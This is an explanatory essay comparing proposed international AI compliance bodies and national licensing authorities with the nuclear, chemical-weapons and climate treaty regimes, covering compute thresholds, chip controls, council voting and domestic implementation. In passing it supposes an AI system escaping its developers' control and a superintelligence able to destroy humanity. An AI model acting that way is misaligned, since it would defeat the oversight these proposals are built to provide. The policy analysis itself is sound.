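# An international AI compliance body with national authorities: models from nuclear, chemical weapons and climate treaties

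## What an international compliance body with national authorities is

An international compliance body is an organisation that checks whether states keep their obligations under a treaty. It seldom deals with companies without involving the member state's national authority, a government office or task force that applies the treaty inside the country and is accountable to the international body for doing so. Governments have built arrangements of this kind for nuclear material and toxic chemicals, and looser ones for greenhouse gases. Researchers and some AI companies now propose one for advanced artificial intelligence, but no treaty has yet created such a body. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions of various kinds.

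A company that wanted to train a very large AI model would apply to its national authority for a licence. The authority would review the planned size of the training run, the security of the data centre and the company's planned tests for dangerous abilities, and could then grant the licence with conditions. Officials would check compliance with those conditions during training, and if the company broke them, the authority would fine it or withdraw the licence under national law. The authority would report to the international body, perhaps once a year, on what it had licensed and what it had found. The international body would then check whether the country has the law it promised, whether the authority has staff who can apply it, and whether the authority's reports agree with other evidence. It would raise any problems with the government, not with the company.

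Splitting the work this way is practical because the state has courts, police and the power to fine, and a company may show its own government trade secrets that it would hide from officials of rival countries. But a government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals has a motive to let its national authority ignore violations, and an international body that reads only the authority's reports may never find out. International inspectors therefore also enter the plants under the nuclear and chemical treaties.

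### Frontier models, chips and compute

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities could put public safety at severe risk. Companies train these models on AI chips, often tens of thousands in one data centre. These processors do the arithmetic of machine learning in parallel. Compute is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

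A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which training a model triggers a duty or a ban. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, put a reporting duty at 10^26. A rule of thumb shows where a given model falls:

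C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 104 days to train it. So an official who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate, without seeing the model, whether the company could have crossed a threshold.

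Regulating by compute is appealing mostly because chips are physical objects that few firms make. This gives governments a hold that they lack over data or algorithms, according to work by Sastry and colleagues that Hatz reviews. The same work notes that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and that controlling hardware may no longer help much once a developer releases a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced. A compute threshold also measures an input rather than danger, and a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian purpose.

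Proponents of an international body argue that one country's rules cannot contain the risks. Someone who steals or downloads a model in one country can use it for an attack in another. A system that escaped its developers' control would not be confined to one country either. A government that expects its rivals to press ahead also has little reason to slow its own companies. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from both misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). Their declaration described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", but it did not amount to agreement on how large the risks are. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) takes that description as a starting point. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review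 contrast the present dispute over AI risks with the near-unanimity that followed Hiroshima.

### Three treaty families

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has two classes of members. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Other members may not make or acquire them, and must accept safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes these terms in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968. It took effect on 5 March 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

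The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any party may leave on three months' notice. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The NPT's drafters gave the job of checking compliance to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957, rather than create a new organisation. India, Israel and Pakistan are members of the agency but not parties to the treaty. The agency had 181 members in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna* (2026). That month its conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd, though the country still had to deposit its acceptance, according to *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请*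 (2026) from the Chinese news site 华声在线.

Three organs run the IAEA. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, meets yearly, elects part of the board and approves the budget. The Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. Of its 35 members, 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and 22 are elected for two years with geographic balance in mind. Wasil and colleagues think an AI body would probably need a similar mix, since the states with the most advanced industry expect a permanent say. The secretariat is the staff, led by a Director General, and the IAEA Statute bars them from taking instructions from any government. They carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

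The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies the same rules to every party. Each promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it has. Each must also submit yearly reports, called declarations, on listed chemicals and the sites that handle them, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. States began signing the convention in 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that are not parties.

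Unlike the NPT, the convention created its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and every state that joins the convention also joins the OPCW. Its structure resembles the IAEA's. According to OPCW's *CSP-30* (2025), all members meet each year in the Conference of the States Parties, where they review compliance and have one vote each. The conference elects an Executive Council of 41 states for two-year terms. The council's composition must take into account fair geographical distribution, the importance of a country's chemical industry, and political and security interests, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. The council supervises the Technical Secretariat, which includes about 100 inspectors.

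The three climate treaties take different approaches to the same problem. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, opened for signature in 1992 and in force since 1994, set a common aim and a duty to report emissions, but no binding limit on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in force from 2005, added binding numerical limits for industrialised states only, and set up a committee with a branch that could declare a state in breach. The Paris Agreement of 2015, in force since 2016, replaced imposed limits with targets that each state sets for itself. Each state then reports on its target and experts examine the report, a method known as pledge and review.

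Nearly every state belongs to the UN climate framework convention. The Kyoto Protocol has 192 parties, but the United States never ratified it, Canada left in 2012, and the protocol's last round of emissions limits ended in 2020. The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, but in January 2026 the United States withdrew from it for the second time.

The three climate treaties share a yearly conference of governments and a secretariat in Bonn. The climate system has smaller committees for particular jobs, but no elected council with the standing of the IAEA's board. Maas and Villalobos class the climate conferences as places for building political consensus, which they treat as a different model from bodies that enforce standards or restrictions.

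### Supranational or intergovernmental

A supranational body can bind states, or people and companies inside them, without each state's separate consent. An intergovernmental body acts only through its member states' decisions and within the powers they have agreed to give it. The European Commission is supranational because it can fine a company in Munich for breaking competition law even if the German government objects. The law of Euratom, the European nuclear community, also binds plant operators directly.

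The IAEA has very little power of that kind. Its Statute allows it to apply safeguards to projects it assists, or where states request them, and requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". The NPT obliges most members to accept safeguards, but under an agreement that each negotiates with the agency. An inspector's right to enter a plant therefore depends on the state having consented twice, first by ratifying the treaty and then by concluding the agreement. When the IAEA's board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues stress that the Council decides whether to impose trade restrictions or take military action.

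The agency can make decisions that a member state opposes, so it is not purely intergovernmental. The board settles most questions by simple majority, so a state can lose a vote about its own conduct. An amendment to the Statute takes effect for every member, including those that voted against it, once the conference has approved it and two-thirds of the members have accepted it. A state that is unwilling to accept the change may withdraw.

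The OPCW is also largely intergovernmental. It can send inspectors to any member state, but each state agreed to this when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the inspectors work under a council of governments. The climate bodies are more clearly intergovernmental because their conference normally decides by consensus.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, proposed a supranational body for nuclear technology. States would have surrendered fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities to it. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, left reactors with the states.

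Many proposals for AI are called "supranational". A few would be, such as an international monopoly over the computing resources for the most dangerous work. In others, which are intergovernmental, states would sign a treaty, apply it through their own authorities and accept outside checks, which is close to how the IAEA already works. A government that joins an intergovernmental body gives up some secrecy and accepts some criticism. In a supranational body, it could also lose the final say over its own companies.

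### Powers that can come apart

Calling for "an IAEA for AI" leaves open which powers the new body would have. Six are worth separating:

- oversight of national authorities, which means judging whether a state's laws and regulators are good enough;
- reporting, the right to receive declarations from states;
- inspection, the right to go and look;
- rule-making, the authority to create or change binding obligations after the treaty is in force;
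- adjudication, the authority to decide with legal effect that a party has broken its obligations;
- sanction, the authority to attach a penalty to that decision.

Existing treaties give international bodies very different combinations of powers. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators but does not license airlines. The Paris Agreement requires states to report but gives nobody the right to inspect their power stations. The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee also had no inspectors, but it could find a state in breach using reports and expert reviews of them. The IAEA may write nuclear safety standards, but outside the projects it assists or supervises, its Statute lets it apply them to a state's activities only at the request of the states concerned.

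Inspection does not require an international body. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear arms, the United States and Russia inspected each other, and a joint commission settled questions by consensus. This worked only as long as both countries cooperated, and Russia halted the inspections in August 2022. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties rely on mutual inspection 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties use inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. Mutual visits become hard to organise when a treaty has many members, and a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

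The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has almost none of the six powers. Its members share information voluntarily and consult one another when they suspect a violation, but it has no formal inspection procedure. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a member, until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues connect this failure with the lack of verification.

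States have been slowest to give international bodies the power to impose sanctions. The IAEA can cut off its own technical help, ask for the return of materials and, by a two-thirds vote of its conference, suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. The OPCW can also suspend a member's rights, and in July 2026 it restored Syria's suspended vote, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). These penalties affect only what a state gets from membership. Both organisations depend on other governments or on the Security Council for penalties that would hurt a state's wider economy, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a measure brought there.

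## The proposed AI bodies and how they divide the work

Nearly all the proposals for an AI compliance body leave part of the work to governments. They differ in how directly the international staff would deal with AI companies. In one design, foreign inspectors work inside the data centre, and a large training run cannot start until they agree to it in writing. In another, the international staff normally do not deal with developers and only judge whether the country regulates AI competently. The loosest designs let governments choose their own commitments and review one another's progress.

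### What began in 2023

In mid-2023, academics, companies, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope called for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the idea lacked a substantive design and drew much criticism.

Fuller designs appeared later that year. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a UN treaty that would regulate training above 10^21 operations. Only a joint international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could train models above 10^24 operations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews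 these texts and a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25.

A joint laboratory is a drastic way to prevent racing. If only one institution may build the most powerful models, it has no rivals. But governments would have to hand over work that they now treat as a national asset, and whoever controlled the laboratory would control the technology. Later proposals differ on this approach. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors kept an international laboratory in a 2024 proposal. Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States government, its allies and companies. Scholefield and colleagues would hold an international research institute to the same rules as everyone else.

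### Bodies that inspect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is the conference version, published in July 2026. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which model would reach that level, so the agreement limits computation instead.

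The agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* would limit training by the number of operations used. Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and would be banned from training above 10^24. Post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model, would have a lower ceiling of 10^23. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, so the agreement would cut the largest runs by more than a factor of ten.

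Chips make these limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to move into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Suppose that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example. An owner who kept all 16 running would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days, but the ban only after years:

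10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A small cluster can therefore stay outside the system without much danger, unless training becomes far more efficient. To keep such clusters from becoming dangerous, the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

An Executive Council would govern the coalition of member states. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. The council would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training runs and update the technical definitions. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The other member states would have no assembly and no vote on the council, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. The United States and China would fund the technical body's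 regular budget.

Under the draft, each government must stop forbidden training on its territory, bring its larger clusters into monitored facilities and empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research. The inspectors who approve training runs work for the US and Chinese governments, not for the technical body. This arrangement is closer to the mutual inspections under the START treaties than to IAEA inspections.

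The argument for such a heavy design assumes that a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, would probably be a catastrophe for everyone. If so, catching most violations is not enough, and relying on a regulator whose government hopes its own companies will win would be reckless. Each of the two leading powers would want to see the other's data centres for itself. The consensus rule makes joining safer for both, since no majority can overrule either. It also helps that few companies supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from ASML in the Netherlands.

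People who doubt the premise will find the design disproportionate. Even those who accept it may worry about the consensus rule, because it lets the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. MIRI's draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence checks and letting members act against a violator themselves. This is realistic about great powers, but it also means that in a serious dispute the council might matter less than what the two governments were willing to do to each other.

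Taiwan poses a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status makes a treaty with China awkward. The drafters cite the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA inspects these facilities through an arrangement with the United States.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so MIRI describes a slower route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate verifiable limits on training and test verification methods together. Other countries would join afterwards.

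*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a preamble almost identical to the MIRI agreement's. It would give much the same tasks to a more conventional organisation, a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency would have a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, nearly the same organs as the OPCW's.

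Every member has one vote in the conference, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold one each, and the conference elects ten more countries for two-year terms, with regional balance in mind. Under the text on If Anyone Builds It, a simple majority of the council settles most questions, including whether to send inspectors at short notice. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority. All members share the cost, on a scale based on the one for UN dues.

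The five permanent members have no veto. Eight votes are a majority of the fifteen-member council, so the ten elected members could approve an inspection in the United States or China even if all five permanent members objected. This avoids the deadlock of a two-member council and gives smaller countries a say over a danger that would also affect them.

The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept a superintelligence agency that could outvote them. The IAEA's board can also outvote a powerful member, but the NPT does not oblige the nuclear powers to accept safeguards on their own facilities. The superintelligence agency would inspect the leading AI powers first, because the chips are there. MIRI's two-member council looks easier to negotiate, though it would be less fair to other countries.

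### Bodies that supervise regulators

Trager and colleagues, twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, worry instead that an inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge its safety will probably learn how the company built it, and could carry that knowledge to a rival country. They would therefore leave oversight of each company to its own government. An International AI Organization would agree minimum standards with national regulators. Under an approach called jurisdictional certification, it would then certify countries, rather than individual companies, if they had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

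The national authority does the regulating. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that it might issue:

- A licence for each model above a threshold, for example 10^24 operations. The company submits its training plan, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks.
- A licence for the company, which must show that its systems are secure and that it followed earlier rules.
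- A licence for large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators must refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects.

A company that operated without a licence would still have to find a data centre willing to risk losing its own licence. Small countries that cannot afford a technical regulator could ask the international organisation to check companies for them, but the home government would still impose any penalty.

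The proposal leaves much of the governance open. It leans towards an independent non-profit, but also considers a UN agency and a partnership of governments and companies like the vaccine alliance Gavi. The board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology, and add other states, technical experts and civil society. The proposal lists voting options, such as weighting votes by GDP or deciding by consensus, without choosing among them. Certified countries could refuse AI products from uncertified ones, which would put pressure on countries to become certified.

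This plan would require little that governments don't already do. Countries accept international audits of their aviation regulators, for example. The United States and China could each supervise their own companies without showing trade secrets to the other. A few willing states could start without a universal treaty. Trager and colleagues note that ICANN, the private body that oversees the internet's domain names, was created without one.

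Because the organisation would oversee companies only indirectly, it could miss a government quietly letting its leading company skip a safety test. The country's laws and its regulator's staffing could still look fine to an auditor. The proposal suggests that the organisation might track who owns AI chips, which would give it some evidence of its own. It also acknowledges that secrets could leak through the standards, because the people who write a good safety test may need to know how the leading companies build models. The proposal covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that private companies do most frontier work and that military arms control will take longer. A government could therefore avoid oversight by putting a training run under its defence ministry.

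Belfield also begins with national regulation, but adds an international agency that could check companies directly. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run, which he puts at around 10^26 operations. In time, the regulator would have to approve the run beforehand and the model's release afterwards. The International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help countries share in the technology's benefits. Its staff would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with national rules and independent test results. They would then monitor chips remotely and, finally, visit data centres.

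Belfield writes that the organisation in Trager's 2023 plan would monitor jurisdictions, while his own agency would monitor projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters. He calls this a spectrum, and his agency would move along it as it grew. The IAEA also started small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

To put pressure on countries, Trager and colleagues relied mainly on product import bans and treated export controls as a useful addition. Belfield would instead restrict chip sales through a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that fell short of the agency's safeguards. The agreement is modelled on the NPT's restriction on nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards.

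This is probably the strongest part of his plan, because so few producers would have to cooperate. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied territory. By comparison, the items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A country also cannot easily get around the plan by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon falls behind the next. The plan would hardly affect ordinary trade. Belfield and earlier co-authors estimated that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of this kind.

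Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He cites antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency with that membership would have no access to one of the two leading AI industries, and Beijing could see the chip agreement as the existing controls under a new name. Belfield replies that his agreement, unlike those controls, would let a country regain access to chips by accepting safeguards. He says much less about who would sit on the agency's board or how it would vote. His plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and he accepts that it would be much less useful if training became far more efficient or spread across many small sites.

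Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would build on existing AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up to test advanced models. These institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use. The treaty is conditional because a government would have to make sure that development paused only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, rather than banning large models as such.

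According to the proposal, the treaty would need American and Chinese membership to work, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. A new international inspectorate is optional, though the proposal suggests one might ease suspicion between states.

Of all the designs, this one could probably start soonest. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the treaty would make an existing practice mandatory. But the text is unclear about who could pause development. The abstract gives that authority to an international network of institutes, while the detailed provisions leave it to governments. The provisions also don't specify whose verdict counts if the British and American institutes disagree about an American model.

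That gap matters because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, a problem that Scholefield and colleagues take from work by Marta Ziosi and co-authors. Other governments would then have to accept its results on trust, and each state could end up clearing its own companies under the treaty. The British institute has also stated that the tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. As of early 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

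### Framework conventions and pledges

Some authors doubt that governments could agree on so much at once. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty with general duties to which governments later add protocols with specific ones. The UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol are an example. A country can join before it is ready to accept inspections or limits, and the treaty can set firm duties where states agree while leaving others vague. This approach could also avoid many separate, poorly coordinated AI treaties.

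States might never agree on the protocols, so Villalobos and Maas would list them in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating each. They would also settle from the start how verification works and which institution does it. Cass-Beggs and co-authors propose nine protocols, on subjects ranging from sharing AI's benefits to controlling its risks. Only the joint laboratory they propose could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards became available.

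The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed it, but none took on any duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is not a fair test of what Villalobos and Maas propose. Still, it suggests that governments can sign a general AI treaty without changing what frontier developers are required to do.

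In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a framework modelled on the 2015 climate accord. Governments would make voluntary commitments and update them regularly under pressure from one another. She argues that such a framework can change as the technology does, and that it can include China, middle powers and developing countries, which an alliance against China could not.

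Her plan goes well beyond the Paris Agreement, however, with mandatory incident reports, common thresholds for closer scrutiny, protection of model weights and independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would strengthen these rules over time, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored them. She takes this stricter half of the plan from nuclear control because she thinks verification has to make up for weak trust. But she does not propose who would sit on the political bodies or how they would vote, and a government's response to the plan would depend heavily on those details.

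On its own, pledge and review would probably be too slow for frontier AI. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A large training run can be over in a few months, so a review that came a year later would take place after the model was finished.

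Others would do without a new treaty for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect progress to come first from non-binding agreements among overlapping groups of states. Huw Roberts and co-authors would strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and institutes. Their main concern is feasibility, since treaties take years to negotiate and the United States, China and the EU regulate AI differently.

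### One training run under three designs

Suppose a company wants to train the model from the earlier example, which needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations and about 104 days on 10,000 chips.

Under MIRI's agreement, the run is 36 times the computation limit, so the national authority has to refuse it. The technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical AI, subject to a veto by either council member, but a general-purpose model of this size would be unlikely to qualify. The company might then propose a smaller model. A model with 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^23 operations, which falls in the monitored band. The government would report the code, the data and the expected computation to the technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the run, and either could demand changes. Once training began, the technical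 body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw something alarming.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the company takes the original, full-sized model to its national authority, which alone grants, refuses or withdraws the licence. The International AI Organization might never hear of this run. If an audit showed that the authority had been granting licences carelessly, the organisation could refuse to certify the country, but by then the company might well have finished the model and put it on sale.

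Suppose that, under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes have set the threshold at 10^25. A training run above it can go ahead, but an institute tests the model at intervals. On day 50, the institute finds that the half-trained model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. It declares the risk unacceptable, and the government must make the company stop. If the government declines, it has broken the treaty, but no international official can switch off the chips.

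The designs differ most when a government wants a training run to go ahead. Under MIRI's plan, a foreign inspector is on site and can refuse it. A certifying organisation might not find out about the run until its next audit. Under the conditional treaty, other countries would know only if that country's own institute shared what it had found.

The table sets the main designs side by side.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | International work | National work |
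|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | United States and China first, others later | Two-member council, by consensus | Track chips, monitor runs, update limits | Ban large runs, gather chips, enforce research limits |
| International Superintelligence Agency (If Anyone Builds It) | Open to all states | 15-seat council, mostly by simple majority | Much the same as in MIRI's agreement | Much the same as in MIRI's agreement |
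| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | A willing core, then as many as possible | Board with seats for leading AI states; voting open | Set standards, certify countries | License models, companies and data centres |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Probably US allies, without China | Largely open | Harmonise rules, monitor projects, later audit data centres | Approve runs and releases, control chip exports |
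| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Must include the United States and China | Network of safety institutes; voting open | Set the threshold, possibly inspect | Test models, order pauses |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | As broad as possible | Conference of members, through later protocols | Verify, once states agree on protocols | Apply general duties, then specific ones |
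| AI version of the Paris Agreement (Palacio, in Pearls and Irritations) | As broad as possible | Technical and political bodies; voting open | Review commitments, test dangerous systems | Set and update commitments, report incidents |

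## National authorities and who checks them

A treaty normally binds only governments. A person or company that does what the treaty forbids commits an offence only if a state has written the ban into its own law. Only that state's officials can then search the premises, seize equipment and prosecute. In June 1994 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Japan had no law against making sarin until its parliament passed one in April 1995, a month after the sect attacked the Tokyo subway.

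A treaty that relies on foreign inspectors still needs a domestic office to receive them. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under START I, the American On-Site Inspection Agency trained inspectors, organised their visits to Russian facilities and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. An AI treaty that put foreign inspectors in data centres would need a similar office to arrange their entry, settle which rooms and records they may see, and deal with the company's lawyers.

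### A law and an office in every state

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass laws that bar people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. These laws must carry criminal penalties that also apply to the state's citizens abroad, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII*. Each state must also name a National Authority and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken.

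The National Authority can be small. Article VII describes it only as a "national focal point" for dealing with the OPCW and other members, so one desk in a foreign ministry would be enough. The US State Department has been the National Authority since a 1999 executive order (reproduced on GovInfo). The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* leaves the arrangements to each state, but warns that an authority needs money, staff and knowledge to coordinate implementation.

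OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of its 193 members had named a National Authority by 31 July 2025, all except Somalia. States have been much slower to pass the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Since 2013 the OPCW has checked national laws for a minimum set of provisions, including definitions, controls on listed chemicals, criminal penalties and coverage of citizens' actions abroad. In 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 states had the full set, 36 had part of it, and 27 had either passed no implementing law or not reported one.

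In 2013, 107 states had the full set. OPCW (2021) counted 118 and OPCW (2022) counted 122, an average gain of just under two states a year since 2013. At that pace, the remaining 63 would finish in about 2058.

Governments supply these figures themselves. The OPCW asks each one for an update every year, and 136 replied in 2025, including only 9 of the 27 states without a reported law. If a government doesn't reply, the secretariat generally leaves its status unchanged. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had the year before, and the OPCW suspects this is partly because their officials had lost track. The secretariat can check some reports against legal texts, since 159 states have sent it the text of some or all of their measures. But the figures cover only what is in the law, so a state can have every provision without ever having prosecuted anyone or visited a chemical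 plant.

National laws also fall behind when the treaty changes. In 2019 the members changed the convention's most restricted list of chemicals, and the changes took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later the OPCW could confirm that the laws of 82 states reflected them. Some of those states had not needed to amend their laws, which refer directly to the convention's list. A compute threshold in an AI treaty may need changing far more often than a list of chemicals. A national statute that refers to "the threshold currently in force under the treaty" would update automatically, although some parliaments would object to letting an outside body change their law.

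Chemical weapons bills are usually delayed because the government has more urgent problems, an election replaces the ministers who understood the bill, ministries disagree, or nobody on the staff knows how to draft it. Of the 27 states, 25 have told the OPCW of a draft, but some drafts have made no progress for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again.

The OPCW responds with help and reminders. In the year to July 2025, its staff reviewed legal texts from six states, held two forums where officials looked for gaps in their own laws, and discussed five new partnerships between pairs of states. They also ran a programme for four influential decision-makers from one country that included advice on getting the country's bill adopted. This work has probably contributed to the gains since 2013, though nobody can say how many states would have passed laws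 anyway.

The gaps are mostly outside the main chemical-producing countries. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States all have the full set, as do all 23 members in Eastern Europe, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. An AI treaty could work with similar gaps at first, since few countries have data centres large enough for frontier training. The gaps would be a bigger problem if companies could move their training to a country that had signed the treaty but never passed the law.

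Even a state with a large industry and a finished text can be slow to bring its law into force. Most of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) took effect only on 1 July 2005. The act covers Indian citizens abroad and the foreign branches of Indian companies.

### Limits that the United States set at home

A state can have every provision on the OPCW's checklist and still give inspectors less than the convention entitles them to. Congress passed the American implementing act in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the convention. Senators worried that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) finds that the need to protect American industry led to the compromises in the Senate's bill.

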